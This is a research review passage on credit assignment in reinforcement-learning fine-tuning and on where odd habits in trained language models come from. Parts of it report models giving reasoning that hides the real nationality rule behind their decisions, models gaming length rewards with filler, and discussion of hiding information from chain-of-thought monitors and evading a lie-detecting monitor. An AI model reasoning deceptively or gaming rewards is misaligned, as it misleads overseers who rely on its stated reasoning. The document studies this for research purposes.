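*GAW-PO* (2026) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses instead of sampled rollouts, and it uses learned weights to reduce the push against individual tokens of the rejected response. One control gave all those tokens the same weight of 0.489, the average of the learned weights. This recovered much of the improvement in stability, so part of the benefit came from weaker negative updates rather than from targeting particular tokens. The learned weights still scored 2.09 points higher than the uniform ones and 3.36 points higher than random weights between 0 and 1.

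Random weights therefore did 1.27 points worse than uniform weights whose average was almost the same. Scattering the weights seems to lower accuracy by itself, so a study that compares its method only with random weights may overstate the value of good targeting. The benefit of the learned weights also depended on the task. They beat uniform weights by 12.95 points on the code benchmark HumanEval+, but on the mathematics benchmarks the variants were mostly within one standard deviation of each other.

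*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* and the SCAPO, span-masking and TACO studies all use GRPO training and include the random or shuffled controls described earlier. These controls show that it matters which tokens get the credit, but they don't show that the favoured tokens exclude incidental ones. The span-masking and TACO studies used three runs for their main results.

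VinePPO's test with one, three and nine continuations isolates the effect of precision better than a random-weight control does. Its scores are averaged over 16 rounds of test sampling, which reduces measurement noise but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. MCPO repeats training more, with five pairs of runs on one model and three on the other. Only the choice of training problems varied between pairs, because the optimizer's seed stayed fixed. Liu and colleagues had no random-weight, entropy-based or length-matched arm, and they list all three as experiments still needed. They also used different training code for the two methods and did not run MCPO at zero strength, so a small difference in the code could have contributed to the result.

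Researchers could easily count phrases in the checkpoints from any of these studies. But three to five runs per arm, which can be enough to compare average accuracy, are too few to compare how much phrase counts vary between runs because of neutral drift.

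## Training comparisons that count redundant or off-target text

A few studies train models with broadcast credit and with finer credit, then measure how much unwanted text each produces. Some of the reductions are large, and in one study the share of reasoning steps that lead nowhere fell from at least a fifth to about a twentieth. But exact step credit gives useless text zero credit rather than negative credit, so better credit assignment alone should not make such text much rarer. A large fall suggests either that the text was leading the model to wrong answers or that the method also penalizes length or repetition.

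### Steps that later reasoning never uses

Zhou and colleagues designed their method, RECAP, to reduce redundant reasoning. It splits each rollout into steps at blank lines. A second language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is not shown the correct answer, then labels how each step depends on earlier ones. The label is "support" if the step needs an earlier step, "context" if the earlier step helps but isn't needed, and "restatement" if the step repeats it.

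RECAP then works backwards from the final answer, which starts with a responsibility of 1. Each step divides its responsibility among the steps it depends on, in proportion to the weight of each link. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a support link has a weight of 1, a context link 0.5 and a restatement link 0. A step with no path to the answer is a dead end and has zero responsibility.

Since a step can also support a long and mistaken argument, RECAP measures how much each step changes the log-probability of the correct answer, $\Delta_i$. If step $i$ has responsibility $r_i$ and the rollout has advantage $A$, its credit is

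$$A_i = \Big(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{M_i}{\bar M}\Big)A, \qquad M_i = r_i\, e^{\,0.5\,\mathrm{sign}(A)\,\Delta_i}$$

where $\bar M$ is the average of $M_i$ over the rollout's tokens. In the divisor example, suppose that the answer depends only on the factorization and the multiplication, that all six lines are equally long, and that $\Delta_i$ is zero. The factorization, the multiplication and the answer line then get +2.25 each, and the verbal tic, the miscount and the redundant check get +1.21. RECAP therefore still reinforces the useless lines, but less than the +1.73 they get under GRPO.

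Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 2,000 problems and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. The accuracy and token figures below are averages weighted by the number of problems in each benchmark. The ranges show how results varied across three language models that labelled the same responses.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Dead-end steps | Responses with an isolated step |
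|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 1,402 | 24–29% | 26–38% |
| GRPO | 79.0% | 466 | 20–25% | 60–75% |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 76.9% | 396 | 10–14% | 20–31% |
| RECAP | 81.9% | 352 | 5–6% | 6–13% |
| RECAP, shuffled responsibility | 79.1% | 340 | Not reported | Not reported |
| RECAP, random responsibility | 78.5% | 343 | Not reported | Not reported |

RECAP was more accurate than GRPO, with shorter responses and far fewer dead ends. On a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it was again more accurate on all four benchmarks, by 2.0 to 5.4 points, but its responses were 1% to 16% longer than GRPO's on each.

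### Random weights also shorten the answers

The last two rows of the table are random-weight controls. Shuffling the responsibility scores within each rollout breaks the link between a step's score and its role in the argument. The model trained with shuffled scores still wrote 27% fewer tokens than under GRPO, and slightly fewer than under RECAP, but its accuracy was about the same as under GRPO. Accurate targeting therefore seems to explain RECAP's gain in accuracy but not its shorter responses.

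It is unclear why random weights shorten responses. Zhou and colleagues used a single training seed, so chance may have contributed, although the shuffled and random runs produced responses of almost the same length. They did not report dead ends for either run. If random weights also reduced dead ends to about 5%, the reduction would have little to do with identifying useless steps.

The plain length penalty also reduced the share of dead-end steps, achieving between 59% and 72% of RECAP's reduction depending on which model did the labelling. It lowered accuracy by 2.1 points compared with GRPO, while RECAP raised it by 2.9. However, Zhou and colleagues tested the penalty at only one strength, and a weaker one might have preserved GRPO's accuracy and still removed many of the dead-end steps.

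RECAP's formula also discourages redundancy in a way that exact credit would not, because it gives different weights to equally good options. Once the model has solved a problem, RECAP gives an unused check 0.7 times the rollout's advantage, while going straight to the answer gets about 1 times the advantage if that response has no dead ends. In a group where half the rollouts succeed and the model chooses each option half the time, the average push on the check's score is

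$$0.5 \times \big(0.7 - 0.85\big) = -0.075$$

where 0.85 is the average credit of the two options. Training therefore steadily discourages the check, even though it does no harm. In an attempt that will fail either way, the signs reverse.

Changes in formatting may explain part of the fall in dead ends. The average step was about 57 tokens long under both GRPO and the length penalty, but 88 under RECAP. If a model puts a redundant sentence in the same block as a necessary equation, the whole block counts as used. Training may encourage this, because the redundant sentence then avoids the lower weight.

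Merging steps cannot explain the whole improvement. During RECAP training, the number of equations in correct responses fell by 24.5% and the number of sentences by 17.3%, while the tokens per equation barely changed. The model therefore wrote less reasoning rather than just using fewer blank lines. But some of what it omitted may have been useful work that it no longer needed to write out.

The labels are also less reliable for redundancy than for logical support. Zhou and colleagues compared Haiku's labels with the consensus of three other models, using the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted links that were right and the share of true links found. Haiku scored 83 for support and 51 for restatement. RECAP's dead-end rate stayed low when two other models labelled the responses, but those models used the same definitions and step boundaries.

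### A short, useless step that spread under GRPO

The final column of the table may be the most relevant to hitchhiking. It shows the share of responses with at least one isolated step, meaning a step that neither uses an earlier step nor supports a later one. This share rose from 26–38% before training to 60–75% after GRPO, although the responses had become much shorter.

These steps were short, making up 10% to 13% of the steps in a GRPO response but only 4% to 7% of its tokens, or roughly one step per response. A stock opening or closing line would produce this pattern, but Zhou and colleagues did not report what the steps contained.

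Other runs suggest that broadcast credit does not always have this effect. DDCA and LEASH, two methods that add adaptive length penalties to a broadcast reward, produced slightly longer responses than GRPO on average, but only 12% to 36% of their responses contained an isolated step, close to the level before training. The penalties could explain the difference, or the single GRPO run could have developed a useless habit by chance. Repeating the GRPO run with different seeds and inspecting the isolated steps would help distinguish these explanations.

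### Crediting the text between answers

A reasoning model often states an answer, continues reasoning and then gives a different one. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) used these intermediate answers to assign credit. They were mainly interested in answer drift, in which a model reaches the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one.

The DASH method searches a rollout for phrases such as "the answer is" and for boxed results. It cuts the text at each answer and checks whether that answer is correct. After the first answer, DASH gives positive credit to text that leads to a correct answer and negative credit to text that leads to a wrong one, whether or not the whole rollout succeeds. If a model changes its answer from 12 to 10 in the divisor problem and then returns to 12, DASH penalizes the text that led to 10 even though the final answer is correct.

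Text before the first answer keeps the usual advantage if the rollout succeeds, gets weak positive credit if the rollout reached the right answer but didn't keep it, and gets no credit if the rollout was never right. In the original divisor example, the miscount is part of this opening text or leads to the first answer, so it would still get its full +1.73.

DASH also has several built-in pressures towards stopping early:

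- Repeated confirmations of a correct answer earn progressively less credit, down to a fixed minimum.
- The penalty grows along each wrong segment. For an advantage of size 1, it starts at 1 and reaches its cap of 3 after two-thirds of the segment.
- A failed rollout that once had the right answer gets partial credit, which shrinks as the text after that answer takes up more of the response.

These rules make it hard to attribute a reduction in useless text to better credit assignment. But a redundant confirmation still gets positive credit, even in a rollout that later fails, where GRPO would penalize it.

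### Fewer changes of approach at the same length

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B with several methods and averaged accuracy over four competition-level mathematics benchmarks. Dr. GRPO is GRPO without the divisions by response length and by the standard deviation.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| GRPO | 57.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for short correct answers | 56.9% |
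| GRPO with DASH | 57.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.1% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 59.5% |

Phrase counts from the two Dr. GRPO runs provide one of the few direct comparisons of wording under broadcast and finer credit. Expressions that signal a change of approach, such as "let me try another" and "alternatively", fell from 1.80 to 1.07 per response. Hedges such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually" fell from 0.61 to 0.53 per 100 tokens. Average response length differed by 0.03%, so shorter responses cannot explain the lower counts.

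Higher accuracy cannot explain the drop in changes of approach either. These expressions were about 4.2 times as common in incorrect responses as in correct ones. The overall count fell by 41%, but the 1.3-point rise in accuracy would have reduced it by only about 2% if the rate within each group had stayed the same.

The counted expressions may not be incidental, since a change of approach may rescue a failing solution. Hedges, which fell by only about 14%, may be closer to incidental text, because in the original model they were about equally common in correct and incorrect responses of similar length.

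Contradictions, detected by phrases such as "this is impossible", rose from 0.85 to 0.96 per response. Lee and colleagues interpret the increase as more deliberate error checking. Accuracy rose on two of the three benchmarks where contradictions became more common, but it fell by 2.8 points on the third, AIME 2025.

The version with Dr. GRPO turns off the penalty that grows along wrong segments. Lee and colleagues say they did this because Dr. GRPO already favours short correct responses. This is doubtful, since Dr. GRPO divides by a constant and so gives tokens the same weight in short and long responses. The other two pressures towards stopping remain. The drop in changes of approach therefore did not require the growing penalty, but it may still depend on the reduced credit for confirmations or the partial credit for failed rollouts.

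For the version with ordinary GRPO, accuracy depended heavily on these additions. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 55.3% without the growing penalty, which is below plain GRPO, and to 54.6% without the partial credit, which is below the untrained model. Crediting segments by whether they led to a correct answer was therefore not enough to improve accuracy. Lee and colleagues do not give phrase counts for these variants or for the model trained with the short-answer bonus. They also do not report how much results varied across repeated training runs.

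### Arguments in the wrong language

Some unwanted text has little to do with length. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn a user's request into a function call, a structured instruction to another program. If a user asks in Spanish for "pan sin gluten", a model might choose the right function but enter "gluten-free bread" as the item. The meaning is correct, but a system that expects Spanish may reject the call.

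Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was trained on Spanish requests. The reward included a judging model's score for the language of each value the trained model entered in a call. In some runs, the tokens of those values also had three times the usual weight. The table gives the share of calls with all values in the right language and the share that were correct overall.

| Training | Right language | Whole call correct |
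|---|---|---|
| GRPO, equal weights | 74.0% | 55.3% |
| GRPO, triple weight on values | 77.7% | 55.9% |
| PPO, equal weights | 71.1% | 45.4% |
| PPO, triple weight on values | 50.8% | 25.9% |

The gain under GRPO is plausible, because the values are where language errors can occur, but it is small compared with other variation in the results. In a separate comparison, Chauhan and colleagues report 81.2% for GRPO with the same reward and do not mention extra weights. The dataset has only 832 requests for training and testing combined, so even testing on all of them would leave a margin of error of about three points on each score.

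The extra weight also increases the total size of the update, and Chauhan and colleagues report no random-weight control. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate correct calls, reached 79.1% for language and 67.4% for whole calls without reinforcement learning.

Chauhan and colleagues attribute the collapse under PPO to normalization over the whole batch, though they did not test this separately. To see how this could happen, suppose a call in the right language earns 2.5 and one in the wrong language earns 1.0, half the calls are right, and a fifth of all tokens belong to values. With equal weights, the average reward per token is 1.75, so a value in the wrong language is 0.75 below average. If the software triples the reward on values before subtracting the batch average, the average rises to 2.45, but the value in the wrong language now earns 3.0. Training would then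 reinforce the error, unless PPO's value network had learned to predict higher rewards on those tokens.

GRPO avoids this problem if it compares whole responses before applying the weights. The same weights can therefore help or harm depending on when GRPO applies them.

Text in the wrong language lowers the reward, so this experiment does not test hitchhiking, the reinforcement of incidental content. The result suggests at most that finer credit can help a model correct an error that the reward penalizes.

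### How the balance of credit changes what a model writes

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, also counted text that their reward penalizes, namely claims that the supplied documents do not support. A checking model marks the words responsible for each unsupported claim. Each marked token gets −1, and the tokens in supported claims split an equal amount of positive credit, so the total for the response is zero. If 10 tokens are marked and 200 belong to supported claims, each of those 200 gets +0.05. All other tokens get zero.

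On RAGTruth, a benchmark for answering from documents, 98.4% of Qwen3-8B's responses contained no unsupported claims after this training. GRPO with a reward based on the proportion of correct claims reached 92.0%. The gap was smaller on a finance benchmark, where this training reached 92.5% and GRPO reached 91.7%.

A model can also avoid false claims by making fewer claims. Li and colleagues therefore measured informativeness, or whether a response keeps enough of the information in the original model's response. On the finance benchmark, they varied the credit for supported tokens while keeping the penalty for false ones.

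| Credit for supported tokens | No unsupported claims | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| Half the balanced amount | 87.5% | 43.4% |
| Balanced | 92.5% | 57.9% |
| Twice the balanced amount | 90.2% | 54.1% |
| Fixed at +1 per token | 49.6% | 77.4% |

The model gave much less information when it received no positive credit. A fixed reward for every supported token led it to give more information but also to make far more false claims. The checker found the same kinds of claims throughout, so these differences come from the balance of rewards and penalties rather than from how precisely the method locates errors. Any study that gives more credit to useful text than to useless text could similarly change how much the model writes.

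Wrongly penalizing supported text did more harm than missing false text. When Li and colleagues relabelled 20% of the supported tokens as false, the share of responses without unsupported claims fell to 76.5% and informativeness fell to 43.4%. Missing 20% of the false tokens reduced these figures only to 87.5% and 55.7%.

### Separating accurate credit from a brevity penalty

Other methods explicitly combine credit assignment with a preference for brevity. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives more credit to core tokens in correct responses and penalizes redundant passages that run too long. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) removes credit from certain words associated with overthinking when the model has an equivalent solution without them. Either method could reduce such text simply because its designers chose to discourage it, even if the credit poorly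 estimates what helped the answer.

Researchers could separate the explanations by training with plain length penalties of several strengths and plotting unwanted text against accuracy. A finer credit scheme would have an advantage if it left less unwanted text than a length penalty did at the same accuracy. Shuffling the credit within each rollout would show whether the advantage depends on assigning credit to the right text. Zhou et al. and Lee et al. each tested a plain brevity reward at one strength, and neither study compared it with the proposed method at matched accuracy.

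Matching length is also useful, but it cannot replace these comparisons. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, response length changed smoothly when GRPO training on agent tasks was stable, whether it rose or fell. A change in length may therefore reflect the stability of a run more than the amount of redundant text.

### Redundant steps and one-word tics

Unnecessary checking is the clearest example of text that is both redundant and incidental. *ReflCtrl* (2025) reduced reflection in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, without retraining it. The model used 32.4% fewer tokens on grade-school problems and 20.9% fewer on MATH-500, while accuracy fell by 0.14 and 0.34 points. Much of the model's reflection was therefore removable, at least when the rest of the response could adjust.

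Length-based rewards hardly affect a verbal tic, which may be only one word long. The short-answer bonus that Lee and colleagues tested gives a correct response a total of $0.2 \times l_{\min}/l$, where $l$ is its length and $l_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest correct response in the group. If $l$ is 5,000 tokens and $l_{\min}$ is 4,500, removing a 500-token check adds 0.02 to the bonus, while removing one word adds about 0.00004. Replacing one phrase with another of equal length does not change the bonus.

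Step-level credit can reinforce a useless phrase more than broadcast credit does. RECAP gives every token in a step the same credit, and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B it limits $M_i/\bar M$ to 5. A useless phrase inside an important step can therefore get up to 2.2 times its broadcast credit. The measure of dead ends would not detect the phrase, because the step that contains it leads to the answer. One could test for this effect by planting a neutral marker inside a useful step and checking whether the marker's frequency drifts further under RECAP than under GRPO.

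## Incidental habits observed in trained models

Most people encounter the problem as an odd habit in a finished model and then look for its cause, whereas a training comparison starts with a method and looks for its effect on the text. In the best-documented case, the reward itself favored the habit, so more precise credit assignment would probably have made it worse.

### OpenAI's goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the cause. In November 2025, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked how often it used certain verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few goblins asked the team to include them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the release of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. The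 increase did not look alarming at the time. OpenAI gives no absolute rates.

A larger increase came with GPT-5.4, and mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in responses that used the "Nerdy" personality. ChatGPT users could choose this personality, which added instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word was about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

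The instructions could explain part of that difference. To find out whether training also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

If the word "goblin" itself raised the reward, it was not incidental, and precise credit assignment would have credited it specifically. Suppose responses average a reward of 0.70 with the word and 0.60 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each case, and the model picks the word 5% of the time. The average reward before the choice is 0.605, so the correct credit for the word is +0.095. Broadcast credit matches this on average, but noise makes it negative in about 32% of the rollouts that contain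 the word. Monte Carlo credit with nine continuations on each side of the word has the same average but is negative in only about 16%. Training would therefore reinforce the word more reliably, and could also reinforce it faster if the method rescales credit to a fixed spread, as VinePPO does.

The audit does not establish whether the reward favored the word "goblin" itself. Responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored that playfulness instead. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with an equally playful word and rescoring the response, but it reports no such test. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures.

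### How the word spread

The habit also appeared without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI applied the reward only with it. During training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. Coupling between occurrences of the same word, which Cheng and colleagues measured, would produce this pattern. If an update adds 0.7 to the word's score everywhere, its probability about doubles, whether it started at 1% or 0.01%. Finer credit would not have confined the word to the Nerdy condition, because reinforcing it there would still have raised its probability elsewhere.

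OpenAI also describes a second way tics can spread, in which developers reuse a model's rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning and the next model learns the tic by imitation. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

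No credit scheme in reinforcement learning can block this second route, because ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an example, regardless of what it contributed. Fine-tuning also resembles the successes-only update that Cheng and colleagues tested, since it has no failed rollouts to lower the probability of shared phrases.

OpenAI responded by changing the reward, the data and the instructions. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favored goblins, and filtered out training data containing creature words. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after the retirement, but the model may still have had the habit. If Nerdy users began to see goblins at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would fall by about 66% with no change to the model.

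GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt that Codex gives the model. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the model to mention them.

### Reasoning that outlives its purpose

The goblins were a stylistic habit. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Biddulph (2025) made the broader claim that much of the reasoning models write before they answer is left over from earlier in training. On this view, the text accompanied rewarded answers at some point, and nothing has since removed it, even if the model no longer needs it.

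To test the idea, Biddulph used a model that Andy Arditi had trained for *Do models say what they learn?* (Arditi et al., 2025). The model approved or rejected loan applications, and a hidden rule rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. Arditi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using eight rollouts per application. A correct decision earned up to 2 points, and formatting and a valid answer earned up to 0.5 each.

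The model learned the rule within about 150 updates and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases, but its reasoning mentioned income, jobs and age as factors, never nationality. For two applicants who differed only in nationality, it described the same $1,090 deficit as a minor concern for the Canadian and a serious risk for the American.

Biddulph predicted that the trained model would give similar answers without any reasoning. Arditi tested this by forcing each response to begin with the recommendation.

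| Condition | Decisions that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Model writes its reasoning first | 99.5% |
| Forced answer, original instructions | 73.6% |
| Forced answer, instructions that ask only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

Biddulph concluded that the reasoning was vestigial and blamed the loss of accuracy on the unfamiliar format, which is a generous reading of the results. Errors rose from 0.5% to at least 18.7% with forced answers. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the forced answers kept between 48% and 63% of the model's advantage over guessing. The unfamiliar format may account for the whole loss, but the test can't separate its effect from the effect of losing useful text.

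Arditi and colleagues found contrary evidence in an earlier test from the same project. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the reasoning fixed, and had the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so the model mostly followed the existing reasoning, even when the application now called for the opposite decision.

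A commenter objected that the swap was artificial. The commenter suggested that the model may decide first, write a justification, and then read the decision back from it because such justifications have always been reliable. Arditi agreed that the reasoning worked as a "reliable cache". The share of unchanged decisions fell to 75% when he let the model add more reasoning after the fixed text, and to about 37% when he deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model continue from there.

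The two kinds of test are compatible if nationality can affect the decision both directly and through the slant of the reasoning. The direct route works fairly well alone, but the decision usually follows the slant when the two conflict. The slant is therefore not incidental in the sense used for the divisor example, since replacing it with the opposite slant would usually produce the wrong decision. The choice of excuse is probably incidental, because it should matter little whether the model cites a deficit or an approaching retirement, as long as both lead to rejection.

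### What finer credit would do to the excuses

Early in training, precise credit would reinforce slanted excuses. Suppose the model rejects half of the American applicants, and a sentence about "financial strain" raises that share to 70%. Monte Carlo credit gives the sentence +0.20, because rejecting these applicants earns reward.

Late in training, neither scheme would change the model much. If the model also follows the rule 99.5% of the time when it samples its training rollouts, about 96% of groups of eight rollouts contain no wrong decision and so give no credit for correctness. Monte Carlo credit would also be close to zero, because the chance of success is almost 1 before and after every sentence. The reasoning stays as it was when learning stopped, which Biddulph also suggests when he describes the patterns as "ossified".

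Arditi and colleagues also trained models on rules about gender, age, education, occupation and net income. Before training, they measured how strongly a model's explicit use of the relevant attribute correlated with correct answers. Training tended to make the model use the attribute openly more often when the correlation was positive and less often when it was negative. The changes were modest, and the researchers warn that their judging model could not always detect when a response relied on an attribute.

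Biddulph takes this as support for the view that training reinforces text that correlates with reward, whether or not the text caused the reward. His main example fits a causal account just as well. One rule approved only applicants whose expenses exceeded their income. A model that openly weighed net income would normally reject those applicants and get the answer wrong, so the text affected the outcome. Exact step credit would therefore also discourage that text.

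Mere mentions are harder to explain. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 42.8% of responses before training on the nationality rule and 43.9% afterwards. Under the gender rule, however, the share of responses mentioning gender rose from about 75% to about 98%. Repeated runs and swap tests would help show whether that rise was drift or whether mentioning gender helped the model decide.

### Whether a length penalty would remove leftover reasoning

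One commenter on Biddulph's post doubted that vestigial reasoning would survive training with a strong length penalty, familiar inputs and a reward based only on outcomes. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it, but noted that the penalty is technically a form of supervision over the reasoning. In the loan task, he expected the model to eventually write no reasoning. That would also remove text that gives some information, though unreliable, about what the model used to consider.

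His post also advises against the penalty because it would reward a model for packing hidden information into fewer words. Lukas Finnveden, whom Biddulph quoted in the discussion, argued instead that longer text gives a model more room to hide information. Neither offered measurements, and Biddulph called for experiments.

Another commenter asked about problems too hard to solve without writing anything down, such as a 20-line proof. Biddulph replied that a model might learn to do five steps at a time internally and still write out all 20. The loan experiment can't test that, because its rule needs only one word from the application. A commenter who had trained a model to file inflated expense claims reported a similar limit. The model still inflated claims after he deleted its reasoning, but he had not managed to build a task in which the model needed to plan and also evaded a monitor that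 penalized openly planning to lie.

A length penalty changes what the model is paid for, so its success would not be evidence for finer credit.

### Illegible reasoning

Some reasoning models drift into text that people can't follow, then finish with a clear answer. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and used GPT-4o to rate how hard the reasoning was to read. All the reasoning models except Claude sometimes wrote illegible passages. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, almost never did, so Jose attributed the habit to reinforcement learning.

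Two of Jose's results for the reasoning model QwQ seem to conflict. When he cut off its reasoning where it became illegible and forced an immediate answer, incorrect answers increased by 36%, which suggests the illegible text was useful. But when he sampled 100 responses to each question, legibility barely correlated with success (an average of 0.061 across questions), as one would expect if the illegible text made no difference.

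The first result is weaker than it looks because, as a commenter pointed out, cutting off the reasoning also removes any clear, useful reasoning that comes later. Jose repeated the test after rating the text in pieces of 500 characters instead of 5,000 and got similar results. Smaller pieces reduce how much clear text is lost at the cut, but everything after the cut is still removed. The model also doesn't normally answer from unfinished reasoning.

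The correlation has its own weakness, because a model may write more nonsense when an attempt is going badly. This could hide any benefit from the nonsense. Another reader gave QwQ complete pieces of its own reasoning and sampled several answers from each. The less legible pieces led to more correct answers, but the difference disappeared when he controlled for length.

Biddulph and others proposed a better test. A researcher would remove the illegible words from a set of responses, or replace them with dots in case the model uses the extra tokens for computation. The researcher would then fine-tune the model on the edited responses. Because this training would adapt the model to the missing words, any remaining loss of accuracy would mean that the words had carried information. One commenter was 90% confident that accuracy would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger loss for models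 as hard to read as OpenAI's o3, but had not run the experiment.

### A habit that came from the server

Part of Jose's evidence later turned out to have little to do with training. He had used copies of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by outside companies. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on the same 100 questions with a different host.

| Host of DeepSeek-R1 | Average illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
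|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon, used by Jose | 4.30 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita, used in the rerun | 2.28 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

With the second host, no response scored above 5 for illegibility. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, the share of incorrect answers fell from 78% to 48%. The first host had probably set the model up badly, and the nonsense came at least partly from how the model was run. Jose accepted that bad setups had contaminated his results and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He thought the Qwen results were less sensitive to the host but was not confident.

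If the nonsense did not appear in the training rollouts, training never gave it any credit, and no credit scheme could have prevented it. The first step in tracing the origin of a strange phrase is to check whether it still appears when the model runs on a different server.

### Producing nonsense on purpose

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026), a student project, avoided that uncertainty by training its own models. The students used GRPO to train two small models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics. They varied the sampling temperature, the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the response length the reward encouraged.

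High temperatures, which make improbable tokens more common, had the clearest effect. At a temperature of 1.5, with a bonus for varied output, several runs kept or improved their accuracy on grade-school problems while producing more and more nonsense. Strings of computer code and foreign words appeared between correct, readable calculations. Runs with a lower temperature or no bonus produced little or no nonsense. In longer training on a broader set of problems, however, nonsense appeared even without the bonus, and the trained model still produced some when sampled at a normal temperature.

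Finer credit seems most likely to help in these runs, because the stray tokens are the kind of contamination TACO is designed to reduce. Exact step credit would penalize nonsense that lowers the chance of success and assign no credit to nonsense the model has learned to work around. It would not help where the bonus itself rewarded unusual tokens.

Some of the same tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in runs with different random seeds. Independent drift should not keep producing the same words, but the runs shared a starting model, so high temperatures may have brought out the same improbable tokens each time. The students did not check how likely the tokens were before training. They judged the nonsense useless from reading the responses, and suggested deleting it and retraining as a stricter test.

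In other runs, the students rewarded the model for moving away from the reference model. It often earned this reward by solving the problem normally and then repeating punctuation for hundreds of tokens. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, its output often stayed readable under the same kind of incentive. In some of these runs, the incentive was a separate term in the training objective. Such a term does not pass through the advantages, so finer credit assignment would not change it.

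The length experiments complicate Biddulph's expectation that a length penalty would remove useless text. The students rewarded responses for being close to a target length, rather than for being short. With a target of 500 tokens, one model sometimes invented a second problem to fill the space. After about 30,000 training examples with a target of 50, a model mostly wrote empty statements that added up to exactly 50 tokens, such as the remark that two runners' speeds "are known", followed by a wrong answer. When a commenter training a model to forecast events penalized reasoning outside a range of 800 to 1,200 tokens, the model's language similarly deteriorated, becoming increasingly strange.

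### Tracing a habit to its cause

A count can establish that a habit exists if there is a suitable baseline to compare it with. For a favorite word, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* recommends checking whether the word appears more often in the model's output than in comparable writing of the same genre. OpenAI's comparison of personalities also showed where a habit was concentrated, and therefore which part of training to examine.

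Finding the source of a habit usually requires access that outsiders lack. OpenAI could search its rollouts, reward scores and fine-tuning data. Without these, commenters on *the unintelligibility is ours* disagreed about why o3's reasoning contained phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Some blamed drift during outcome-based training, and others blamed a poor starting point or a flawed training setup. A researcher who had seen checkpoints from before o3's safety training reported that those checkpoints lacked the extreme repetition but already used words with unusual meanings. If so, at least two stages of training contributed. Similar words in later OpenAI models might come from training on o3's reasoning, but the commenters could not confirm this.

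Diagnostic scores can help show whether a model still relies on its reasoning. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, compare the probability of an answer with the original reasoning, $p$, and with none, $q$:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ln p - \ln q}{-(\ln p + \ln q)}$$

A score near 0 means the reasoning was unnecessary, and a score near 1 means the answer depended on it. For a second score, the researchers replaced the reasoning with an equally long passage about an unrelated task, to separate the value of the content from that of having more tokens. They validated the scores on models they had fine-tuned to have specific faults, not on models trained with reinforcement learning.

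The necessity score needs careful interpretation when a model is nearly certain of its answer. Treating the loan model's accuracies as probabilities, with $p = 0.995$ and $q = 0.813$, gives a score of 0.95. This implies that the reasoning was almost entirely necessary, but Biddulph used the same figures to argue that it was vestigial. The scores also apply to a whole passage of reasoning, so they would not reveal a useless phrase inside a useful argument.

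Even a complete history of a habit can't show whether finer credit assignment would have changed the outcome. OpenAI does not describe how it assigned credit in the goblin runs, and the loan and student projects used GRPO throughout. Testing the effect of finer credit requires repeating the training with only the credit scheme changed.

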